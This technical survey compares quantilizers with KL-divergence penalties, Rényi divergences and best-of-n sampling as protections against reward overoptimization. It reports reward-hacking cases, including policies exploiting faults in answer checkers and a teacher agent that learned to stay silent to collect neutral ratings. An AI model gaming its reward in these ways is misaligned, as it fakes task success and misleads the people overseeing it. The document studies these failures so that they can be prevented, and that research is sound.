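A smaller range of rewards allows a much weaker penalty. If designers cap the reward, as Stuart Armstrong suggested, by giving no credit for profit above $1,000, a β of $430 guarantees a ratio of at most ten. The trader then researches its investments 42 per cent of the time and causes a crash about 0.04 per cent of the time, roughly four times the human's rate. Its average credited profit is $545, compared with $1,000 for a 0.1-quantilizer. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that the KL-penalized trader cannot earn more than the quantilizer, since the ratio is at most ten for both.

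Capping the reward can itself cause problems. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns include rare, very large gains and losses, and an agent with a capped reward has no reason to take their size into account.

The two methods are most similar when the reward is pass or fail, as when a program checks a model's answer to a mathematics problem. The optimum under the KL penalty then multiplies the base probability of every accepted answer by one factor and that of every rejected answer by a smaller one. As the penalty weight β goes to zero, this optimum approaches the base distribution restricted to accepted answers, which is a quantilizer with *q* equal to the base model's pass rate.

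Suppose a base model passes the checker 20 per cent of the time, and a tenth of its accepted answers are wrong and exploit a fault in the checker. The KL-penalized optimum makes those exploits at most five times as common at any β, and they remain a tenth of the accepted answers.

Training does not necessarily reach this optimum, because what a network learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that this can make exploits rarer or more common than they are among the base model's accepted answers. In one experiment where it made them rarer, increasing β to 0.3 raised the proportion of exploits back to the base model's level and reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. A KL penalty helps in this setting only if the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise produce.

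The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty. Without it, the formula no longer describes the target of training, and neither cap applies to the resulting model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues examine what happens when the proxy reward has no upper limit. They write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true reward and *X* is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since some people are thousands of times as rich as the average, while height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

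Their first theorem is that if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of scores above a high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, which contributes at least *c* to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly *c*/*t* times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it approaches zero as *t* grows.

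For example, suppose the base probability of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*². A score above one million then has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising this to one in 100,000 adds at least ten points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The probability ratio for those scores is ten million, which a quantilizer could reach only if *q* were one in ten million or less.

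Another theorem extends this to language models, which build an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. The KL-penalized objective then has no maximum, as an earlier forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, states. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero also has almost the same average true reward as the base model, so its proxy reward can be enormous while its answers are barely better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

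The outcome is much better if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other. In that case, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper bound. The proof in the paper's appendix appears to assume its conclusion in the last step, but a simpler argument follows from independence. Since exp((*V* + *X*)/β) is exp(*V*/β) times exp(*X*/β), the optimum favours high true reward just as it would without error. If both follow a standard normal distribution, the average true reward is 1/β.

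#### What this means for quantilizers

Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that samples from the base distribution but keeps only actions whose proxy reward is at least *t*. They suggest this could model a satisficer. The agent is also a quantilizer whose *q* is the probability that an action drawn from the base distribution reaches *t*, so raising *t* lowers *q*.

They prove that the same division holds in the limit when errors are independent of the true reward. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true reward, the average true reward returns to its value under the base distribution as *t* rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the errors have very light tails, the average true reward rises without bound.

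A quantilizer with a very small *q* can therefore waste its optimization in the same way. But the KL result is worse, because it allows unlimited proxy reward with almost no divergence. At any fixed *q*, a quantilizer's average score is at most 1/*q* times the average absolute score under the base distribution, so it is finite whenever that average is finite.

#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

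Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores for Llama's text were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. The scores for the random sequences also looked light-tailed with the Pythia model, but were ambiguous with Starling.

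They then used an automated search to find inputs that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable as ordinary text that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Such inputs would not cause catastrophic Goodhart, though a stronger search might find worse ones.

Even if a reward model's errors are light-tailed, a KL penalty may not protect the true reward, because the errors are probably not independent of it. Earlier experiments had found that too much optimization reduced true reward even with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward probably explains this, since answers that trigger a large error may also be bad.

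They give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed and the score contains errors only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero, but they are large enough that nearly all the highest scores come from mediocre answers. The true reward therefore stops improving as selection becomes stricter. (The paper gives its limit as 0, though the calculation appears to give 1.)

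Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty proxy without correcting the proxy, and recommends improving the reward signal instead. Quantilization is also a hedge of this kind, because it limits the damage but leaves the proxy as it is.

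### A scale of strictness

KL divergence and the largest probability ratio are two points on a scale known as Rényi divergence. For an order α above 0 and other than 1, it is

*D*_α(π‖*p*) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ π(*a*)^α *p*(*a*)^(1−α).

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that three familiar measures lie on this scale:

- At order 1, it is the KL divergence.
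- At order 2, it is ln(1 + χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the policy's average probability ratio minus 1.
- At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

The divergence never decreases as the order rises, because higher orders give more weight to large ratios. A limit at a higher order is therefore stricter than the same limit at a lower one.

Van Erven and Harremoës also show that when a distribution is restricted to an event, the divergence at every order is minus the logarithm of the event's probability. A quantilizer does this when it keeps the top fraction *q*, so its divergence is ln(1/*q*) at every order and its chi-squared divergence is 1/*q* − 1. Other policies usually have different divergences at different orders. According to *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010), the values agree only if the probability ratio is the same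 for everything the policy does.

A 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9. The table gives the highest crash probability that each kind of limit would allow in the trading example if designers set that limit to the 0.1-quantilizer's value.

| What the designers limit | Limit | Highest crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 32% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 3% |
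| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 0.1% |

Some measures, such as total variation distance, are even weaker than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.1 would let the trader move 10 per cent of its probability from the bank to the crash. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the base distribution is perfectly trustworthy. They prefer KL divergence partly because keeping it finite rules out any action that has zero probability under the base distribution, as quantilizers also do.

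#### Stricter penalties for language models

Several researchers have moved from KL divergence towards stricter measures. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a reward learned from a fixed set of human judgements. Those errors tend to be worst for answers unlike any that people have judged.

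They measure this with a coverage coefficient, which is a policy's average probability ratio and equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence. For a *q*-quantilizer, the coefficient is 1/*q*. Their method adds a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a way to train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. They prove that, with this penalty, the amount of data needed to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient rather than on the highest coefficient among all the policies the model could learn. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues separately proposed chi-squared penalties to prevent reward hacking.

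Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond directly to catastrophic Goodhart by limiting Rényi divergence at an order α above 1. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring answers, the best policy has the form

π(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*) × max(*U*(*a*) − *t*, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where the limit determines the threshold *t*. Answers that score below *t* get no probability, as with a quantilizer. At order 2, an answer's probability ratio rises in a straight line with its score above the threshold. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so all answers above the threshold approach the same ratio. The limiting policy is a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, the formula instead approaches the exponential one for a KL penalty. The two methods are therefore opposite ends of one family.

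Zhang and colleagues prove that at any fixed limit, the expected proxy reward stays finite for a broad class of heavy tails. This class excludes power laws such as the 1/*t*² example, but a quantilizer's cap covers that example too.

They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with penalties of orders 1 to 10. Since common reward models appear light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the proxy scores to powers of up to ten while keeping their signs. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty, higher proxy scores no longer reliably meant higher true reward, while the relationship was steadier with higher-order penalties. Raising the scores to a power would not have affected a quantilizer, because it kept the ranking of answers the same.

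### When the base distribution is a learned model

All these comparisons assume that the base distribution is trustworthy. For a language model, that distribution usually comes from a network trained to predict what people write, so a policy can stay close to it and still behave unlike people.

Cohen and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Suppose a human never takes some action, while a model of that human gives it a probability of one in a million. The model is an excellent imitation by the usual test of how well it predicts what the human does. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the human, because it sometimes takes the action that the human never takes.

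Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might explain the human's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the human well.
2. Construct another program that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
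3. Until the event occurs, no amount of data can distinguish the two programs. The imitator must give the second one some weight, which depends only on how much longer it is.
4. Once the event occurs, an agent can adopt the reward-seeking behaviour, and its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small because the imitator already considers that behaviour possible.

If the second program is 20 bits longer, its relative weight is about one in a million, and the agent needs at most about 14 nats of KL divergence to follow it for the rest of its life. The theorem's bound depends on the length of the code that describes the reward, the event and a number that sets the reward target, plus a small constant. It does not depend on how long the agent runs or how reliably the humans avoided such behaviour.

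More training data helps very little. A larger dataset includes more of the simple events, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated event that has never happened before. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

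#### The silent teacher

To look for a similar effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, played the student and also served as the base distribution. A separate model rated how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and those ratings were the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The software limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base distribution to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

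The agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns were also short, so more of them fit. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern of silence. Staying silent then added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently.

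GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget.

| Comparison | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% |

Silence did not become less frequent when the conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the KL divergence of a whole conversation instead of the average per token.

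A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. They infer that the agent was further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral.

The experiment is only limited evidence for the theorem itself, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. It supports the narrower claim that training can amplify a simple behavior that is unlike a human's but to which a predictive model still gives some probability.

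#### Does the problem reach quantilizers?

The theorem is about KL divergence, but part of its reasoning also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the base distribution. If that distribution is an imitator of a human, the quantilizer can make the imitator's own mistakes more likely, along with the human's. It might therefore do something the human never does, which a quantilizer based on the real human would not.

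The size of the risk depends on *q*. Suppose the imitator gives a reward-seeking policy a probability of one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among whole policies would follow that policy at most 1 time in 100,000, while an agent with the same KL divergence could follow it 20 per cent of the time. But with a *q* of one in a million, the quantilizer could follow it every time. In the teaching experiment, 10 nats corresponds to a *q* of about 1 in 22,000 and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million, so a quantilizer with so small a *q* might well have learned to stay silent too.

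The 0.1-quantilizer's advantage also depends on choosing among whole policies, because the cap compounds when an agent quantilizes each action separately.

#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base distribution with a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the human's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

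Under the paper's assumptions, the correct explanation is in the set with high probability. When it is, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the human. The same reasoning would restore a quantilizer's guarantee, because an agent that takes no action more than 1/*q* times as often as the imitator also takes none more than 1/*q* times as often as the human.

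Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator needs less help over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum even over an unlimited number of steps. But it may still need a human at any point, and an agent tied to human behaviour may be less capable than an unrestricted one. The exact method is also impossible to compute in practice. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models could miss the same explanation.

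## Is best-of-n sampling a quantilizer in practice?

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from a language model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It is not a quantilizer, but like a quantilizer that keeps the top 1/*n* of answers, it makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as the language model does, so Taylor's cost bound applies to it too. Running an actual quantilizer takes little more effort than best-of-*n*, at least when the choice is among complete answers.

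### The same cap with a different shape

Best-of-*n* can return an answer only if it is among the *n* draws. Each draw from the base model produces answer *a* with probability *p*(*a*), so the chance that *a* appears at least once is at most *n* × *p*(*a*). Best-of-10 therefore makes no answer more than ten times as likely as a single draw does, and its expected hidden harm is at most ten times the base model's.

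Suppose scores vary continuously, so ties never occur. An answer's quantile is the share of the base model's answers that score below it. A 0.1-quantilizer draws evenly from quantiles between 0.9 and 1. Best-of-10 makes an answer at quantile *u* 10*u*⁹ times as likely as the base model does, because the other nine draws all have to score lower. That ratio is 10 at the top, 3.9 at quantile 0.9 and 0.02 at the median.

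| | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Average quantile | 0.909 | 0.95 |
| Chance of an answer from the top 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Chance of an answer outside the top 10% | 35% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |

Best-of-10 is subject to the same cap as the quantilizer, so Taylor's optimality theorem implies that the quantilizer has the higher average. Best-of-10 reaches the cap only at the very top and stays below it everywhere else.

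In the invented trading example, best-of-n sampling gives up profit for almost no extra safety. An agent that takes the most profitable of ten human actions causes a crash about 1 time in 1,000, almost exactly as often as the 0.1-quantilizer. But 35 per cent of the time, none of the ten actions is better than the index fund. On average, the agent earns $6,421 and does $5,997 of damage, a net gain of $424, compared with the quantilizer's $797.

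### Running a quantilizer on a language model

To run a 0.1-quantilizer, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 answers to the prompt and score them.
2. Set a threshold at the score that the top 100 answers reach.
3. Draw new answers until one reaches the threshold, and return it.

The last step takes ten draws on average. The developer could instead pick uniformly from the original 100 high-scoring draws. A common answer appears among those draws more often than a rare one, so a uniform pick keeps the base model's proportions.

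*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses the third step under the name "rewind-and-repeat". For any one prompt, the paper's formula for the resulting policy is that of a quantilizer, where *q* is the chance that a single draw reaches the threshold. Using the same threshold for every prompt would therefore give different prompts different values of *q*. If one in ten answers to an easy question reaches the threshold but only one in 10,000 answers to a hard question does, the cap is ten for the easy question and 10,000 for the hard one. To keep *q* fixed, developers have to estimate the threshold separately for each prompt.

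*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a version that needs only one batch. It draws *N* answers, keeps the top *N*/*M*, and returns one of them at random. The probability ratio never exceeds *M*, whatever the batch size. With *M* = 10, a batch of ten gives best-of-10, and larger batches come closer to the 0.1-quantilizer.

| Answers drawn | Answers kept | Average quantile | Chance of an answer outside the top 10% |
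|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 35% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.946 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.950 | 4% |

Sriraman and Block write that the total variation distance between this method and the exact policy is at most 1/*N*. That cannot be right, because the distance is 0.35 for a batch of ten. The 1/*N* bound does hold for the difference in average quantile, which is enough for their main theorem.

### Judging by KL divergence

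Researchers usually compare such methods by how much they improve answers for a given KL divergence from the base model, and on this measure the ranking reverses. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 nats and an average quantile of 0.909. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a *q* of about 0.25 and an average quantile of only 0.877. No policy with that divergence can average more than about 0.9095, so best-of-10 is almost optimal. Beirami and colleagues find the same pattern in their examples and conclude that best-of-*n* is better than rewind-and-repeat.

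This does not contradict Taylor's theorem, which concerns a cap on the largest probability ratio and not on the average logarithm.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula researchers had been using for best-of-*n*'s KL divergence, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-*n* can at most double the preferred answer's probability, so its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats for *n* = 10 and 5.91 for *n* = 1,000, and keeps growing.

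The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. For *n* = 10 and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.00018 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues asked the model Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already quite inaccurate at *n* = 20. Published comparisons that rely on it can therefore exaggerate how far best-of-*n* moves from the base model.

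### Why more samples can make answers worse

Raising *n* loosens the cap, and past some point the answers themselves get worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much worse. (Audrey Huang also led the 2024 work on chi-squared penalties.) They compare best-of-*n* with some better policy and call the shortfall in true reward its regret. They assume that the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers is ε². Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

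*R* × *C*/*n* + √(*n* × ε²).

Here *R* is the highest possible reward and *C* is the better policy's coverage coefficient, or average probability ratio. The first term falls as *n* grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises, because the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

The second term follows from the same reasoning as Taylor's cost bound, with the squared error as the hidden cost. Best-of-*n*'s expected squared error is at most *n* times the base model's, so its average error is at most the square root of that. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for *n* = 100 and 1 for *n* = 10,000. The second bound is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

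For any *n*, even the ideal one, best-of-*n* sampling has regret of at least about ε^(2/3) in some cases, while the best possible algorithm achieves about ε. If ε is 0.001, those regrets are about 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-*n* does nearly as well as any algorithm when the better policy's largest probability ratio is small, as it can be for questions with right and wrong answers.

#### InferenceTimePessimism

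Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the strength of selection from the number of draws. It approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty of weight β. Under that policy, an answer's probability relative to the base model rises linearly with its reward above a threshold.

1. It draws *N* answers and scores them.
2. It finds the threshold λ at which the weights max(score − λ, 0)/β average 1 over those answers.
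3. It draws another *N* answers and goes through them in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw.

Like rewind-and-repeat, this is a form of rejection sampling, but the probability of accepting an answer rises gradually with its reward instead of jumping at a cutoff. The target policy's probability ratio stays below roughly *R*/β however many answers the algorithm draws. Under a KL penalty of the same weight, the ratio can grow exponentially with *R*/β, and so can the number of draws that rejection sampling needs.

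With the right β, the algorithm's regret is within a constant factor of the best possible, and the guarantee does not weaken as *N* grows. But the right β depends on *C* and ε, which designers may not know. They have the same problem when choosing *q*.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on several problem sets, drawing up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics problems. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

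| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The new algorithm clearly helped with OASST, where best-of-*n* did worse than no selection. Many of the other differences in Huang and colleagues' experiments were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because they picked the best β for it but kept *n* at 8,192. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* mostly gave better answers or needed fewer draws.

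### A quantilizer under another name

Adam Block co-wrote both papers, and the later one is more favourable to best-of-*n*. Sriraman and Block judge a policy by its win rate, the chance that its answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two of the base model's answers the wrong way round. By these measures, best-of-*n* with the right *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but it still deteriorates when *n* is too large.

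Their remedy is to penalize only the part of each probability ratio that exceeds a limit *M*. The policy maximizes

E_π[*U*] − *R* × Σ *p*(*a*) max(π(*a*)/*p*(*a*) − *M*, 0),

where the proxy reward *U* lies between 0 and *R*. Breaking the limit never pays. Moving 1 per cent of the probability to an answer that is already at its limit costs 0.01*R*, and it cannot raise the average reward by more than that. The best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring answers as much probability as the limit allows, which is how Taylor's optimality proof arrives at the quantilizer. Sriraman and Block prove that the solution is the base model restricted to its top 1/*M* of answers. This is exactly a 1/*M*-quantilizer, though they do not call it one.

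They prove that the policy's shortfall in win rate, compared with any better policy, is at most a constant times the sum of three quantities:

- the part of the better policy's probability that lies above the limit *M*
- *M* times the reward model's error rate
- 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of draws

Drawing more answers therefore never weakens the guarantee. Suppose the reward model misranks 1 per cent of pairs. An exact 0.1-quantilizer has a win rate of 0.95 by the reward model's own ranking. At most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 of that can be false, so the true win rate is at least 0.85. The guarantee is highest at about *M* = 7, where it is 0.859, and disappears by *M* = 100.

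This lets designers choose *q* if they can estimate the error rate from human comparisons, which answers part of Demski and Garrabrant's objection. But a disastrous answer lowers the win rate by the same amount as a slightly disappointing one. A 1 per cent chance of disaster lowers it by at most 0.01, so the *q* with the best guaranteed win rate could still be far too small for a task where rare failures matter most.

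Sriraman and Block report no experiments. They expect best-of-*n* to remain the dominant method where it is acceptable for performance to fall at large *n*, because *M* needs tuning just as *n* does.

### Softening the choice

Another way to weaken selection is to choose among the *N* draws at random, favouring those with higher scores. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) analyse soft best-of-*n*, which picks each draw with probability proportional to exp(*s* × score). They convert scores to quantiles between 0 and 1. When the sharpness *s* is zero, the method reproduces the base model, and as *s* goes to infinity it becomes ordinary best-of-*n*.

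They prove that the KL divergence from the base model is at most

ln(*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)e^(−*s*))).

The fraction inside the logarithm also caps the probability ratio. With ten draws and a sharpness of 2, the cap is 4.5. At that sharpness it stays below e² (about 7.4), however many answers the method draws. For ordinary best-of-10, the bound on KL divergence is ln 10 (2.30 nats), which is looser than the 1.40 nats from the usual formula.

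As *N* grows, soft best-of-*n* approaches the optimum under a KL penalty, not a quantilizer.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the method's regret. Higher sharpness reduces the loss from picking mediocre answers, but it makes the bound depend less on the reward model's typical error and more on its worst error. Softening therefore gives a better bound only when the worst error is much larger than the typical one. If the reward model is perfect, ordinary best-of-*n* has the better bound. Both bounds divide the error by the square root of the total base probability of the top-scoring answers. If that probability is one in a million, the error is multiplied by 1,000, so the bounds may be nearly uninformative for long texts.

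In their experiment, the small model Olmo-2 1B answered prompts from a safety-test dataset, and another language model judged how harmless the answers were. With a strong reward model, selection improved the answers substantially. With a weak one, ordinary best-of-*n* got worse at large *n*, and softening the selection reduced the decline, though all the harmlessness scores stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

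None of these four papers cites Taylor. Huang and colleagues build on earlier work about rejection sampling and on the reinforcement learning principle that an agent should assume the worst where it has little data. Sriraman and Block start from the same work on rejection sampling and appear to have reached the quantilizer independently, ten years after Taylor's paper.

### Training a quantilizer, and longer tasks

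*Risk-Averse AIs*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to prefer safe gains to risky ones. In 2026, a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked the essay's authors whether they knew of quantilizers. One author called quantilizers a cool idea but thought that how to train one was an open problem. In other online discussions, people have replied that sampling is already enough to implement one. They say a developer can take a model that seems safe, estimate a threshold and reject the answers below it, or simply use best-of-*n* as an approximation.

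These views are compatible, because sampling and training are different tasks. Sampling selects from the model's output without changing the model, and it takes about 1/*q* draws per answer. Ten draws are practical for a *q* of 0.1, but a million draws are impractical for a *q* of one in a million. Training would produce a network that gives the selected kind of answer on the first draw. Developers can approximate this by training a model on its own best answers, and Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers did so with best-of-*n*. But the trained network only approximates the selected distribution, as happened with Carey's game-playing agents, so the cap on probability ratios no longer holds exactly.

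Best-of-n sampling also provides no guarantee about the model it starts from. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey observed that prompting a model like GPT-3 makes it act as a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. That probability is usually tiny. If it is one in a billion, a 0.1-quantilizer over the answers can make an answer at most ten times as likely as it would normally be given the prompt, but up to 10 billion times as likely as it is in human writing in general.

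Long tasks raise the compounding problem that Taylor described. Some systems apply best-of-*n* block by block, choosing the best of several continuations before generating the next block. Beirami and colleagues prove that the limit on KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. For ten blocks with ten candidates each, the limit is 14 nats, and selection can make a whole answer up to 10 billion times as likely as it would otherwise be.

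Selecting among complete attempts keeps the cap at ten. A coding agent could do this by finishing a task in ten isolated copies of a project and submitting one of the results, because the other nine attempts affect nothing outside their copies. An agent that trades shares or sends emails cannot undo nine of ten attempts. It would have to predict how each plan would turn out before acting, and the selection would then favour plans whose results the agent overestimates, as well as those that the reward model scores too highly.

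## How does research on reward overoptimization use the idea?

Researchers who study reward overoptimization rarely use quantilizers, although some of their recent guarantees closely resemble Taylor's. The best-known measurements of overoptimization and a leading proposal for preventing it both come from papers that cite Taylor in one sentence and do not test a quantilizer.

### Measuring the rise and fall

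In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Using human judges would have required a huge number of judgements, so the OpenAI researchers replaced them with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward.

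The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. These smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, supplied the proxy reward. The researchers then optimized a language model against each one, using best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold reward well:

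- For best-of-*n*, it is *d*(α − β*d*), which peaks at *d* = α/(2β).
- For reinforcement learning, it is *d*(α − β ln *d*), which peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline set in later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

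The curves show averages over many questions, and results on single questions are much more erratic. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best answer according to the proxy was a sponge out of ten samples, a tornado out of 100, and a pothole out of 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, the kind of Goodhart effect that quantilizers were meant to address. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy.

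Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty made the model settle closer to its starting point, which a developer could also achieve by ending training early. At a given KL divergence from the starting point, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how much the model changes in each update, so training was still somewhat restrained without a KL penalty.

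This finding does not apply to quantilizers, which cap each probability ratio instead of an average. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward as best-of-*n* at a much higher KL divergence.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that the gain in true reward over the base model is at most

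σ √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))).

Here *K* is the KL budget, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed.

Until the budget *K* reaches roughly ln(*pM*), it limits the gain, which can grow with the square root of *K*, as Gao and colleagues had observed. Beyond that point, the data limit the gain, and this limit rises slowly with *pM*. Increasing *pM* from 1,000 to a million raises the maximum gain only from about 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

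A *q*-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(1/*q*), so the result also suggests how small a useful *q* can be. With *pM* at 1,000, a *q* much below 1 in 1,000 adds little benefit. The result doesn't show how small *q* can safely be, because it assumes a normal distribution, which almost rules out rare disasters.

The formula describes the best result that the data allow, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall. To show that a policy can come close to this result, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. A trained reward model is less accurate than the ideal proxy, and the formula does not describe the loss of true reward that results.

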